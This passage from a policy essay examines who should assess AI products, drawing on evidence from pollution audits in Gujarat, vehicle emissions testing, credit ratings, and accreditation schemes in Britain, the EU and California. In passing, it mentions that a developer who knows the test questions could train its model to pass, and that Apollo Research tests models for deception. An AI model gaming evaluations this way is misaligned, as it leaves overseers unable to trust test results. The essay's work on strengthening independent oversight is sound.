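Critics of public evaluation usually object that government lacks the staff. Robert Califf said in 2024 that the FDA did not have enough staff to police AI adequately, and he supported CHAI partly for that reason. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it promised to spare the staff who review devices. O'Neill and Makary hoped AI would help, and reported that the agency's internal tool had cut some review tasks from days to minutes. Faster reading would help the FDA review more applications, but would not give it new evidence about how a product performs on patients.

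The more government tries to test, the more serious the shortage is. A 2022 bill in Congress would have given another regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, 75 new posts to deal with automated decisions. If a public laboratory for health AI had 75 testers, and each test occupied five of them for a month, it could carry out 180 tests a year. That might be enough to cover every sepsis alarm on the market and many other high-risk products. It would be far too few to repeat each test after every update or in every hospital, since a single hospital may run 300 tools.

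Government therefore has good reason to limit its testing when it lacks staff, but it could still concentrate on products that could kill people if they failed and that hospitals struggle to test themselves.

Political control is the harder problem. Following an order from President Trump, O'Neill and Makary described their goal as sustaining America's global dominance in AI. An agency with that goal has a reason to approve American products, much as a testing firm has a reason to please its clients. Gizmodo also reported that the administration had directed NIST to focus entirely on advancing AI. Officials under such instructions may still test honestly, but they are not disinterested.

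A government can also be strict in ways that outsiders can't understand. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A week later, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government disclosed, and that civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating. A public evaluator that keeps its methods and reasons secret loses much of its advantage over a private one, because voters and courts have little to judge it by.

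Health devices are in a somewhat better position because the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for many of the products it clears. Still, in the two years after March 2024, one administration sent officials to sit on CHAI's board and the next denounced CHAI. A hospital that signs a five-year contract for an AI tool can't assume that the public evaluator's priorities will last that long.

### Outsiders with a right of access

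Raji and colleagues shared much of the distrust of private assessors, but they doubted that government would soon have the staff, skill and speed to inspect AI by itself. They argued that outsiders whom no company had hired, such as academics, journalists and civil-society groups, had made many of the most important discoveries about harmful algorithms, and they focused on how to make such people effective.

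They compared AI audits with inspection schemes for such things as toys, organic food, company accounts and nursing homes. They concluded that a third-party audit may work no differently from a company checking itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has to do little afterwards, so a buyer learns very little from the label "third-party".

Raji and colleagues considered lack of access the biggest weakness in AI auditing. Every scheme they surveyed gave inspectors some right to see confidential things, such as a factory floor or a clinical record. Researchers who study AI often work without such a right, at some legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened a German group with legal action. Outside AI evaluators also lack legal protections that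 researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software have, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

Put together, the recommendations in *Outsider Oversight* might work like this for Lantern:

1. Nurses at several hospitals report late alerts to a national database of AI incidents.
2. A public oversight board notices the pattern and picks an accredited auditor, which it pays from a common fund.
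3. The developer has to let the auditor run test cases through an interface like NIST's. It does not have to hand over its code.
4. The auditor compares the results with a precise standard, such as how many cases the alarm should catch six hours before a patient deteriorates.
5. A summary of the report goes into a registry, where other hospitals can find it.

Public evaluation would fix several faults in the arrangements described so far. The developer could not seek out a lenient auditor or hide the result, and the second rural hospital would learn what the first had found.

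A right of access in health care would have to cover hospitals as well as developers. Lantern's software works properly when vital signs arrive on time, so an auditor testing it through an interface would find nothing wrong. The fault shows up only in a hospital's logs of when nurses entered the readings. Hospitals might resist sharing these logs, because the same records could help a patient's lawyer.

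Relying on complaints can miss problems in places where people report less. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets. If small hospitals report fewer AI errors because they have fewer people to notice them, auditors would go mostly to hospitals that already monitor their AI closely. The board would have to send some auditors where nobody had complained.

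To protect trade secrets, Raji and colleagues suggest limited disclosure. In one of their examples, from financial auditing, the regulator keeps certain defects in an audit firm's work out of its public reports if the firm fixes them within 12 months. That gives the firm a good reason to act, but it would be a poor rule for a sepsis alarm, since other hospitals could keep using a faulty product for a year without knowing. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the parts may depend on each other. For instance, access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

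The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) takes a similar position on AI in general. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets eight conditions for effective outside assessment, and warns that a badly designed scheme could ignore the harms that affect people most or protect companies more than the public. Miranda Bogen, one of its authors, said in an interview published the same day that outside testers can't change how companies behave on their own. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Bogen named four things that have to accompany their work:

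- Standards of measurement. Two testers should not reach different results on Lantern because they define sepsis differently.
- A way to report failed checks to people outside the company who need to know, such as the hospitals using the product.
- A duty to fix what the testers find.
- A clear division of responsibilities, so that the developer, the tester and the regulator can't each assume that another will act.

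The duty to fix matters most here because neither access nor independence creates it. An auditor could have every right to inspect Lantern and publish a damning report, and hospitals might still keep using it because they have years left on their contracts. Someone needs the legal power to order a repair or a withdrawal, and that is nearly always the government. The argument for outside auditors therefore also depends on a public regulator, though one that mostly acts on other people's findings.

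CDT also shares some of the start-ups' fear of capture. A companion paper warns that assessment rules can become "regulatory moats" that keep smaller competitors out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The same paper notes that industry's proposals focus on catastrophic risks and may miss civil rights harms. CDT wants the rules designed more carefully, whereas O'Neill and Makary responded by withdrawing official support.

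### How far companies have opened up

Frontier developers have begun to grant some of this access voluntarily. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked them to embed several outside organisations with different expertise. It says the evaluators should control what they write and disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. It also says no AI company should own them, do other significant business with them or make their reward depend on what they find.

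A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. According to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those the developers' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), envisaged when it described outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate".

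Anthropic still chose its evaluators. One of them is Accenture, a consulting firm that has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. If that business is significant, the arrangement falls short of the open letter's conditions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice away from companies by having a central body accredit and fund evaluators.

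Google and AVERI, an AI auditing institute founded in January 2026, piloted a way for an evaluator to test a model without Google seeing the test questions, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Google's researchers thought the method would be most useful for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies, which may have their own secrets to protect.

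## Whether the party that pays shapes the finding

A company that chooses and pays its assessor tends to get a more favorable report, at least when nobody checks the assessor's work. The best evidence comes from industries outside AI where economists could compare assessors' reports with someone else's measurements, or see what happened when the payer or the number of competing assessors changed.

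### Where conflicts come from

Commercial assessors want their clients to hire them again. If they also sell advice, they can lose far more than the audit fee by failing a client's product. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic therefore matters even if Accenture's evaluators are honest.

A non-profit can depend on the companies it judges, even though it has no shareholders. CHAI, for example, agreed to take a share of some start-ups' revenue. Evaluators can also depend on companies for access, even when no money changes hands. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators of frontier models need developers' cooperation to see the next model, so they may feel pressure to soften their findings. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that do such evaluations, so they presumably know the problem well.

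Hospitals have a conflict of interest when they build, invest in or compete with the tools they test. Something similar seems to have happened at Moody's, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Two investment firms together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than its rival Standard & Poor's to companies in which those two firms had important investments. The gap was wider for investments that were larger or held longer. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to worry about a laboratory whose owner has invested in Lantern or a competing product.

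A taxpayer-funded agency does not need repeat business, but it still has a conflict of interest if the government has also ordered it to promote the country's AI industry.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

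Plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when doing one properly at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. This happened under rules that looked strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate.

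Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
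2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced repeat inspections, or backchecks, of a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges did not audit plants of this kind themselves, so they had no clients among them to please.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

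The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had some of those plants backchecked, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the backchecks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors favoured readings just below the limit, which made a plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

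| Arrangement | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining gap in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and those firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. The honesty of the reports therefore depended on the rules as well as on the auditors' character, so licensing only reputable firms to audit AI would not be enough.

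About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports had the most effect where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was only slightly over.

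The size of the improvement depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each separately. They also argued that the parts depend on each other. Auditors who get higher fees but face no checks can pocket the money. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with backchecks. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring may not measure. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but everyone under the new rules got that change at the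 same time, so something else could have caused the rise. A government that adopted only the central fund could not count on an 80% reduction in false reports.

According to 3ie (2019), which supported the research, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random, fixing their fees and having academic auditors recheck their work in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300.

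AI assessments would be harder to backcheck. Two people who sample the same pipe ten days apart measure roughly the same thing, and a second team could rerun Lantern on the same patient records if both teams used the same definition of sepsis. But if an assessor judges that a frontier model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, a second team could not check that judgement against a single measurement.

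### Garages that compete for drivers

In Gujarat, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. Studies of vehicle testing show what happens when assessors compete for clients.

New York State fixes the price of an emissions test, so private garages can't win customers by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing facilities between 2007 and 2010. A garage's pass rate was a little under 0.1 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so that difference means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through.

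The study was not an experiment, and garages with many neighbours may differ from others in ways that it missed. But several of its findings suggest that the garages were trying to keep customers:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.
- Competition had a larger effect on cars built before 2001, whose test results were easier to manipulate.
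- New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones.
- Competition made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the garage the next year. The test fee was only $11 in most of the state, but maintaining and repairing a car such as a 2006 Jeep could bring in more than $2,200 a year, so a garage that lost a customer could lose much more than the fee. A fixed test price therefore left the main conflict of interest in place.

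Stricter limits may not help much. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government uses tenders to decide how many firms may test vehicles in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) covers more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When a new competitor entered, the chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from about 90% to 95%, which halved the share of cars that failed. The increase was largest where the existing firm had been a monopoly, and additional competitors made little difference. This could explain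 the small effect in New York, where many garages already had competitors.

Some firms became more lenient at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes. Fine-particle pollution then rose by about 20% at nearby monitoring stations. The increase is surprisingly large because earlier research in California found that repairs after failed tests had no measurable effect on air quality.

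These results raise doubts about Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, in which the threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep competing private regulators strict. Chile's government could also revoke a firm's right to operate, and its enforcement was already intensive, but competition still made the firms more lenient. Barahona and colleagues suggest that this is because the government can't spot a cheating firm by its unusually high pass rate if all the firms pass too many cars. They recommend giving each market to a single firm, chosen by competitive tender, or assigning drivers to particular firms.

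The parallel with health AI depends on who the customer is. Most drivers want their cars to pass, since other people breathe most of the fumes, and a developer also wants its product to pass. A hospital that hasn't yet bought Lantern would rather know the truth, so laboratories competing for hospitals' business might have a reason to be accurate.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit ratings offer a test of that idea because rating agencies used to charge the investors who relied on the ratings, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974.

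*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began to charge them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

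Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets these findings as a sign of better information, since a company may tell an agency more once the two have a contract. After agencies started charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. More recent evidence is mixed. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with two agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

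Being paid by the company they assess can make assessors more lenient, but it can also give them better access to information. An AI developer might likewise show more to an assessor it has hired. The developer's cooperation would matter less if the law gave assessors a right of access, as Raji and colleagues recommend.

Payment by users also creates conflicts of interest. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), a paying investor's position can bias a rating, though scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces the bias. A hospital that has already signed a contract for Lantern has much the same conflict as an investor who already owns the bond being rated.

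Two assessors paid by different parties may work better than either alone. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover that company. A laboratory paid by Lantern's developer might be more careful if it knew a group of hospitals was paying for a second test.

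### When honesty pays

An assessor that cares only about money will be honest if

p × L ≥ G

where p is the chance that someone exposes a false pass, L is what the assessor would then lose, and G is the income it keeps by being lenient. Critics of issuer-paid ratings make much the same argument in words, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025): paying clients distort ratings when agencies have too little fear of penalties or a lost reputation.

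Suppose a verifier could keep $1 million of business by passing a product that should fail. If the chance of exposure is 5%, exposure must cost the verifier at least $20 million to offset that gain on average. If the chance is 25%, $4 million is enough.

Many assessors don't have $20 million to lose. If a small firm's assets and future profits are worth $3 million, a fine above that amount would add no deterrence, and the chance of exposure would have to be at least one in three to deter the firm. For small assessors, raising p or reducing G is therefore more practical than threatening very large penalties.

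Gujarat's reform probably changed auditors' incentives in three ways. Backchecks raised the chance that a false report would be caught, better pay gave auditors more to lose, and random assignment with a flat fee removed most of the reward for leniency.

Random checks work best on assessors that do many small jobs. If an auditor fakes ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one gets checked is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A verifier that falsely passes a single frontier model would face only a 20% chance of being checked. Testing sepsis alarms in hundreds of hospitals is more like auditing factories. Without rechecks, though, a false pass would still be unlikely to be discovered, because staff often don't notice the cases an alarm misses.

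The formula also assumes that assessors know when they are being lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that auditors who become deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Penalties would deter such auditors less, because they sincerely believe their reports, but assigning a different auditor might still help.

### Comparing the remedies

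**Assigned assessors and pooled fees** have the best evidence behind them, though mainly when used together. If a common fund pays but the developer still chooses the assessor, lenient assessors will get more work. The money could come from an industry levy, insurers, a fund run by a regulator or businesses that use AI for high-stakes work. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both want accurate risk estimates, but they recommend no specific model because there is so little evidence. They wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but most of that year's laws and bills let developers choose their assessors.

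Random assignment also limits one kind of government conflict of interest, because an official who wants a domestic product to pass can't assign it to a friendly assessor. The official may still influence which assessors are eligible.

Rotating assessors looks weak by itself. Gujarat already had its three-year limit when auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. A client that must change assessors can choose another lenient one, so someone else needs to make the choice. Each new assessor also has to learn how the client's systems work. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

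**Cooling-off periods** stop people from moving straight between an assessor and a company it assesses. They address an individual's hope of a better job, but the New York garages were protecting the firm's income. Their inspectors mostly earned hourly wages, and earlier research found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. None of the studies above tests cooling-off periods directly, but these periods would probably do little to stop a firm from being lenient to keep a client.

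Bans on advisory work would address the problem seen in New York, where the garages' main reward was the repair business. But an assessor with no other income depends more on each audit client. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want assessors to avoid getting a large share of their revenue from any one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. To stay below 15%, an assessor would need at least seven clients, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may need a higher limit, unless assessors also work for other kinds of clients.

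Disclosure costs little, but it may not improve audits. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Because the regulator knew this, it reviewed the reports only as a formality, and they didn't improve. Disclosure is more useful when readers can turn to another source or refuse to buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, along with standard contract terms that would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. They also want to bar payment that depends on the result, as California's law does, but acknowledge that an auditor may still think a good report will bring in the next contract.

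**Liability for negligent certifiers** would raise L. A patient harmed by a sepsis alarm could sue the laboratory that carelessly approved it, but would first have to discover that the software had failed, and the laboratory would need enough money or insurance to pay. Penalties can also come very late. S&P and Moody's reached settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, but only after those ratings had contributed to the financial crisis. Requiring assessors to carry insurance would help cover damages and give insurers a reason to examine how assessors work. Making the lead auditor sign the findings is much simpler, and has improved financial audits, according to research cited by Brundage and colleagues.

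### When few assessors are competent

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing.

Some safeguards would shrink this pool further. A long cooling-off period would exclude people who have recently built frontier models and understand them best. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit. They would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company and require others on the team to disclose theirs. Auditors would also have to justify and disclose any departure from the usual rules. These are sensible compromises, though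 Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could sign work done mostly by a conflicted subcontractor.

Assigning assessors and paying them from pooled fees doesn't require a large number of assessors. Evidence from Chile suggests that a single assessor can be stricter than several competing ones if a public body awards the work for a fixed term and can then give it to someone else. The threat of losing the work is credible only if another assessor could do it. Duflo and colleagues also warn that, in recent American experience, having very few firms in a market did not keep their reports reliable without oversight.

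Backchecks require a second group of competent people, but a smaller one. The imagined public laboratory, whose 75 testers could carry out 180 tests a year, could recheck one in five of 900 private tests. In health care, university researchers with no competing product could do this work, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. In frontier AI, a government institute is the most obvious candidate, and Britain's has more than 100 technical staff. They could repeat a verifier's tests to find out whether the verifier had reported them truthfully, but they would find it harder to show that the verifier had left out an important test.

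## How assessors are accredited and supervised

Backchecks can show whether an assessor reported truthfully, but someone first has to decide who may be an assessor. Most industries use accreditation, the formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. Accreditation works well when everyone agrees how to measure something, such as lead in paint. It helps much less with AI, because two competent laboratories can test the same product and get different answers.

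### The chain of supervision

In the usual arrangement, a public authority recognises an accreditor, the accreditor approves assessors, and the assessors judge products or organisations. Britain's national accreditor is UKAS, a non-profit company that the government has appointed. Suppose the developer of Lantern, the invented sepsis alarm, wants a British certificate showing that it manages AI properly. The chain would work roughly like this:

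1. A certification firm asks UKAS to accredit it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.
2. UKAS reads the firm's procedures, checks its auditors' qualifications and watches them carry out a real audit.
3. People at UKAS who took no part in that assessment decide whether to accredit the firm, and for which kinds of work.
4. The firm audits Lantern's developer and issues the certificate.
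5. UKAS returns periodically, and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

Accreditation of AI assessors is still new. UKAS has described its project to accredit ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers as part of the market the British government wants to build. In the United States, the accounting firm Aprio won accreditation in July 2026 to certify organisations against an international AI governance standard, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

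Accreditors need supervision too. Those in different countries inspect one another, and the ones that pass agree to recognise each other's work. But assessors pay their accreditor, so accreditors have the same conflict of interest that assessors have with their clients. EU law partly addresses this by allowing each member state only one national accreditor, which may not compete with the others. In the United States, several private accreditors compete for business. A study of competing vehicle testers in Chile suggests that the EU rule is safer, though it did not cover accreditors.

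### What the standards require

Each level of the chain has its own international standard.

| ISO/IEC standard | Who must meet it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 17011 | Accreditors | Offer no testing, certification or consultancy; watch assessors at work; check each one at least every two years |
| 17025 | Testing laboratories | Employ competent staff; show that each test method suits its purpose; estimate the uncertainty of results; compare results with other laboratories where possible |
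| 17065 | Product certifiers | Do not design, make or sell the products they certify, or advise clients on them; leave the final decision to people who did not do the evaluation |
| 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Give clients no consultancy on their systems; visit at least once a year; repeat the full audit every three years |
| 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Meet 17021-1, use auditors who understand AI and its risks, and allow enough time for the audit |

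A buyer can learn different things from a laboratory's report and a product certificate. The report covers only what the laboratory tested, so a report on one version of Lantern does not cover the next. A product certifier has a continuing duty, so it would have to decide whether an update to Lantern requires a new evaluation.

A management-system certificate covers the organisation, not its products. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore forbids companies from putting the certifier's mark on their products, where customers might take it to mean that the products had been tested. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, makes auditors better informed about AI, but their audits still do not test models.

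### Where accreditation stops helping

Accreditation can do little to settle disagreements among experts about how to test a model. Epic and researchers at the University of Michigan, for example, used different definitions of sepsis to evaluate Epic's first sepsis model and got very different results. A laboratory could have followed either method under ISO/IEC 17025, provided that it justified the method, applied it correctly and reported it honestly. The accreditor would check those things, but would not normally decide which definition of sepsis matters to patients.

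Laboratories in older fields can also show their competence through proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. An organiser could do the same for laboratories that assess sepsis alarms, using a set of patient records, and would quickly identify the careless ones. But the organiser would first need an agreed list of the patients who had sepsis, and there is no equivalent list for judgements about the dangers of frontier models.

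Britain is trying to improve the testing methods themselves. In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, asked for evidence on which problems in AI testing its new Centre for AI Measurement should tackle first. Crick (2026) explained in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far those results apply in the buyer's setting. NPL has long experience measuring uncertainty, but judging how far results apply in a buyer's setting is harder because it depends on things no laboratory can standardise, such as whether nurses at a rural hospital enter vital signs on time.

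In the meantime, accreditation can still exclude firms with unqualified staff, and it forces the rest to keep records that others could use to repeat their work. But buyers may take an accredited laboratory's report as proof that the laboratory tested the right things.

### Britain's plan to begin with people

The British government consulted assessors, regulators and companies before publishing its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance. It found that the market had uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and difficulty keeping up with AI, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. Customers also had no standard way to tell a good assessor from a bad one. Governments often respond to that problem by introducing accreditation or certifying assessors' processes, the law firm Wiggin (2025) noted.

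The government considered three possibilities, which would work as follows for a firm that tests Lantern:

- Professional certification would cover individuals, such as the statistician who designs the test.
- Process certification would cover the firm's procedure for testing a sepsis alarm.
- Accreditation would cover the firm as a whole.

The government decided to start with individuals. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the other two are longer-term goals, which the government remains open to as the industry develops. This order makes sense because a government can already check whether a person understands statistics, software and conflicts of interest, but can't easily certify a testing process until people agree on what it should be.

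According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a study of how AI assurance might become a profession, professionalisation usually involves training or certification, and sometimes codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. Britain has begun on several of these. In June 2026 an AI Assurance Consortium chaired by BCS, a professional body for computing, started work with government support. Its first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that different assurance jobs need, and a map of the information that assessors need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). These are meant to lead to a professional certification scheme. The government also promised an innovation fund for new assurance methods, which includes NPL's new centre.

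Unlike the Gujarat reform, the consortium's three tasks would not change who chooses or pays the assessor. The map of information needs could make it easier for assessors to ask for evidence, but clients could still refuse unless Parliament created a right of access.

The roadmap was also an economic plan. The UK government counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to the use of AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. According to the government, third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so Britain has fewer independent assessors than the 524 companies counted.

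### The EU's notified bodies

The European Union chose a more formal system. Under its AI Act of 2024, a public notifying authority in each country examines, designates and supervises the assessors, called notified bodies, that check certain "high-risk" AI systems before sale.

The Act's independence rules are fairly strict. A notified body must be independent of the developer, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the developer's competitors. Neither the body nor its assessors may help to design, market or use high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that would compromise their judgement. These rules would have excluded a laboratory at a teaching hospital that was developing a rival to Lantern. But developers generally choose and pay their notified body, so the body still has its main incentive to be lenient.

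Many high-risk systems will never go to a notified body at all:

- For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the developer assesses its own system.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the developer can assess its own system if it has fully applied official European standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For AI in regulated products, the product's own safety law decides. A manufacturer that may skip outside assessment under that law can still do so, but only if it has also applied official standards or specifications covering the AI Act's requirements.

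Medical devices belong to the last group. European device law lets manufacturers certify most of the lowest-risk devices themselves, but a notified body must generally assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Lantern would almost certainly need this assessment in Europe, where Congress's exemptions for decision-support software do not apply. The body would check Lantern against device law and the AI Act in a single assessment. Bodies that assess devices are already supervised more tightly than they once were, partly because of a scandal over French breast implants.

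*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed the main rules for the listed sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation attributes the delays to late technical standards and governments' slow progress in setting up authorities and assessment systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities.

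Late standards leave notified bodies without an official benchmark. They can also push more developers towards notified bodies, because a biometrics company can't avoid outside assessment by following a standard until that standard is available.

Products already on the market also get a generous exemption. If the developer lawfully sells one copy of Lantern before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change would end the exemption. This gives the developer a reason to delay major improvements, even though the software's accuracy can decline as patients and medical practice change.

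Few organisations may be ready to do the assessments. After negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. If so, no device assessors had been designated under the Act at the time of the warning. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks because governments would have less than two years to designate the bodies, which would have to assess every affected product in the same period. Its members are paid for these assessments and would benefit from easier designation, but that does not change how little time there would be.

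Roughly 50 bodies already assess medical devices under the EU's device regulation. As a stopgap, the July regulation lets them assess AI as well if authorities have checked their independence and competence. The preamble describes this as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. That deadline is about six months before the device rules take effect, so a body that applies on the last day could still be waiting for approval when its clients most need an assessment.

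A new system of codes will show which products and AI technologies each body is competent to assess, so designation to assess one kind of AI won't automatically cover another. For AI systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, the regulation's preamble makes the European Commission responsible for any outside assessment needed before sale.

The AI Act's requirements may shrink. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the Act does, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases. A notified body hiring AI specialists in 2026 therefore can't be sure how much of their work the law will still require in 2028.

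### California's registry

California's AB 1405, the companion to its law on independent verification organisations, is much lighter than the European system. The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measured how many cases Lantern catches would probably not need to register.

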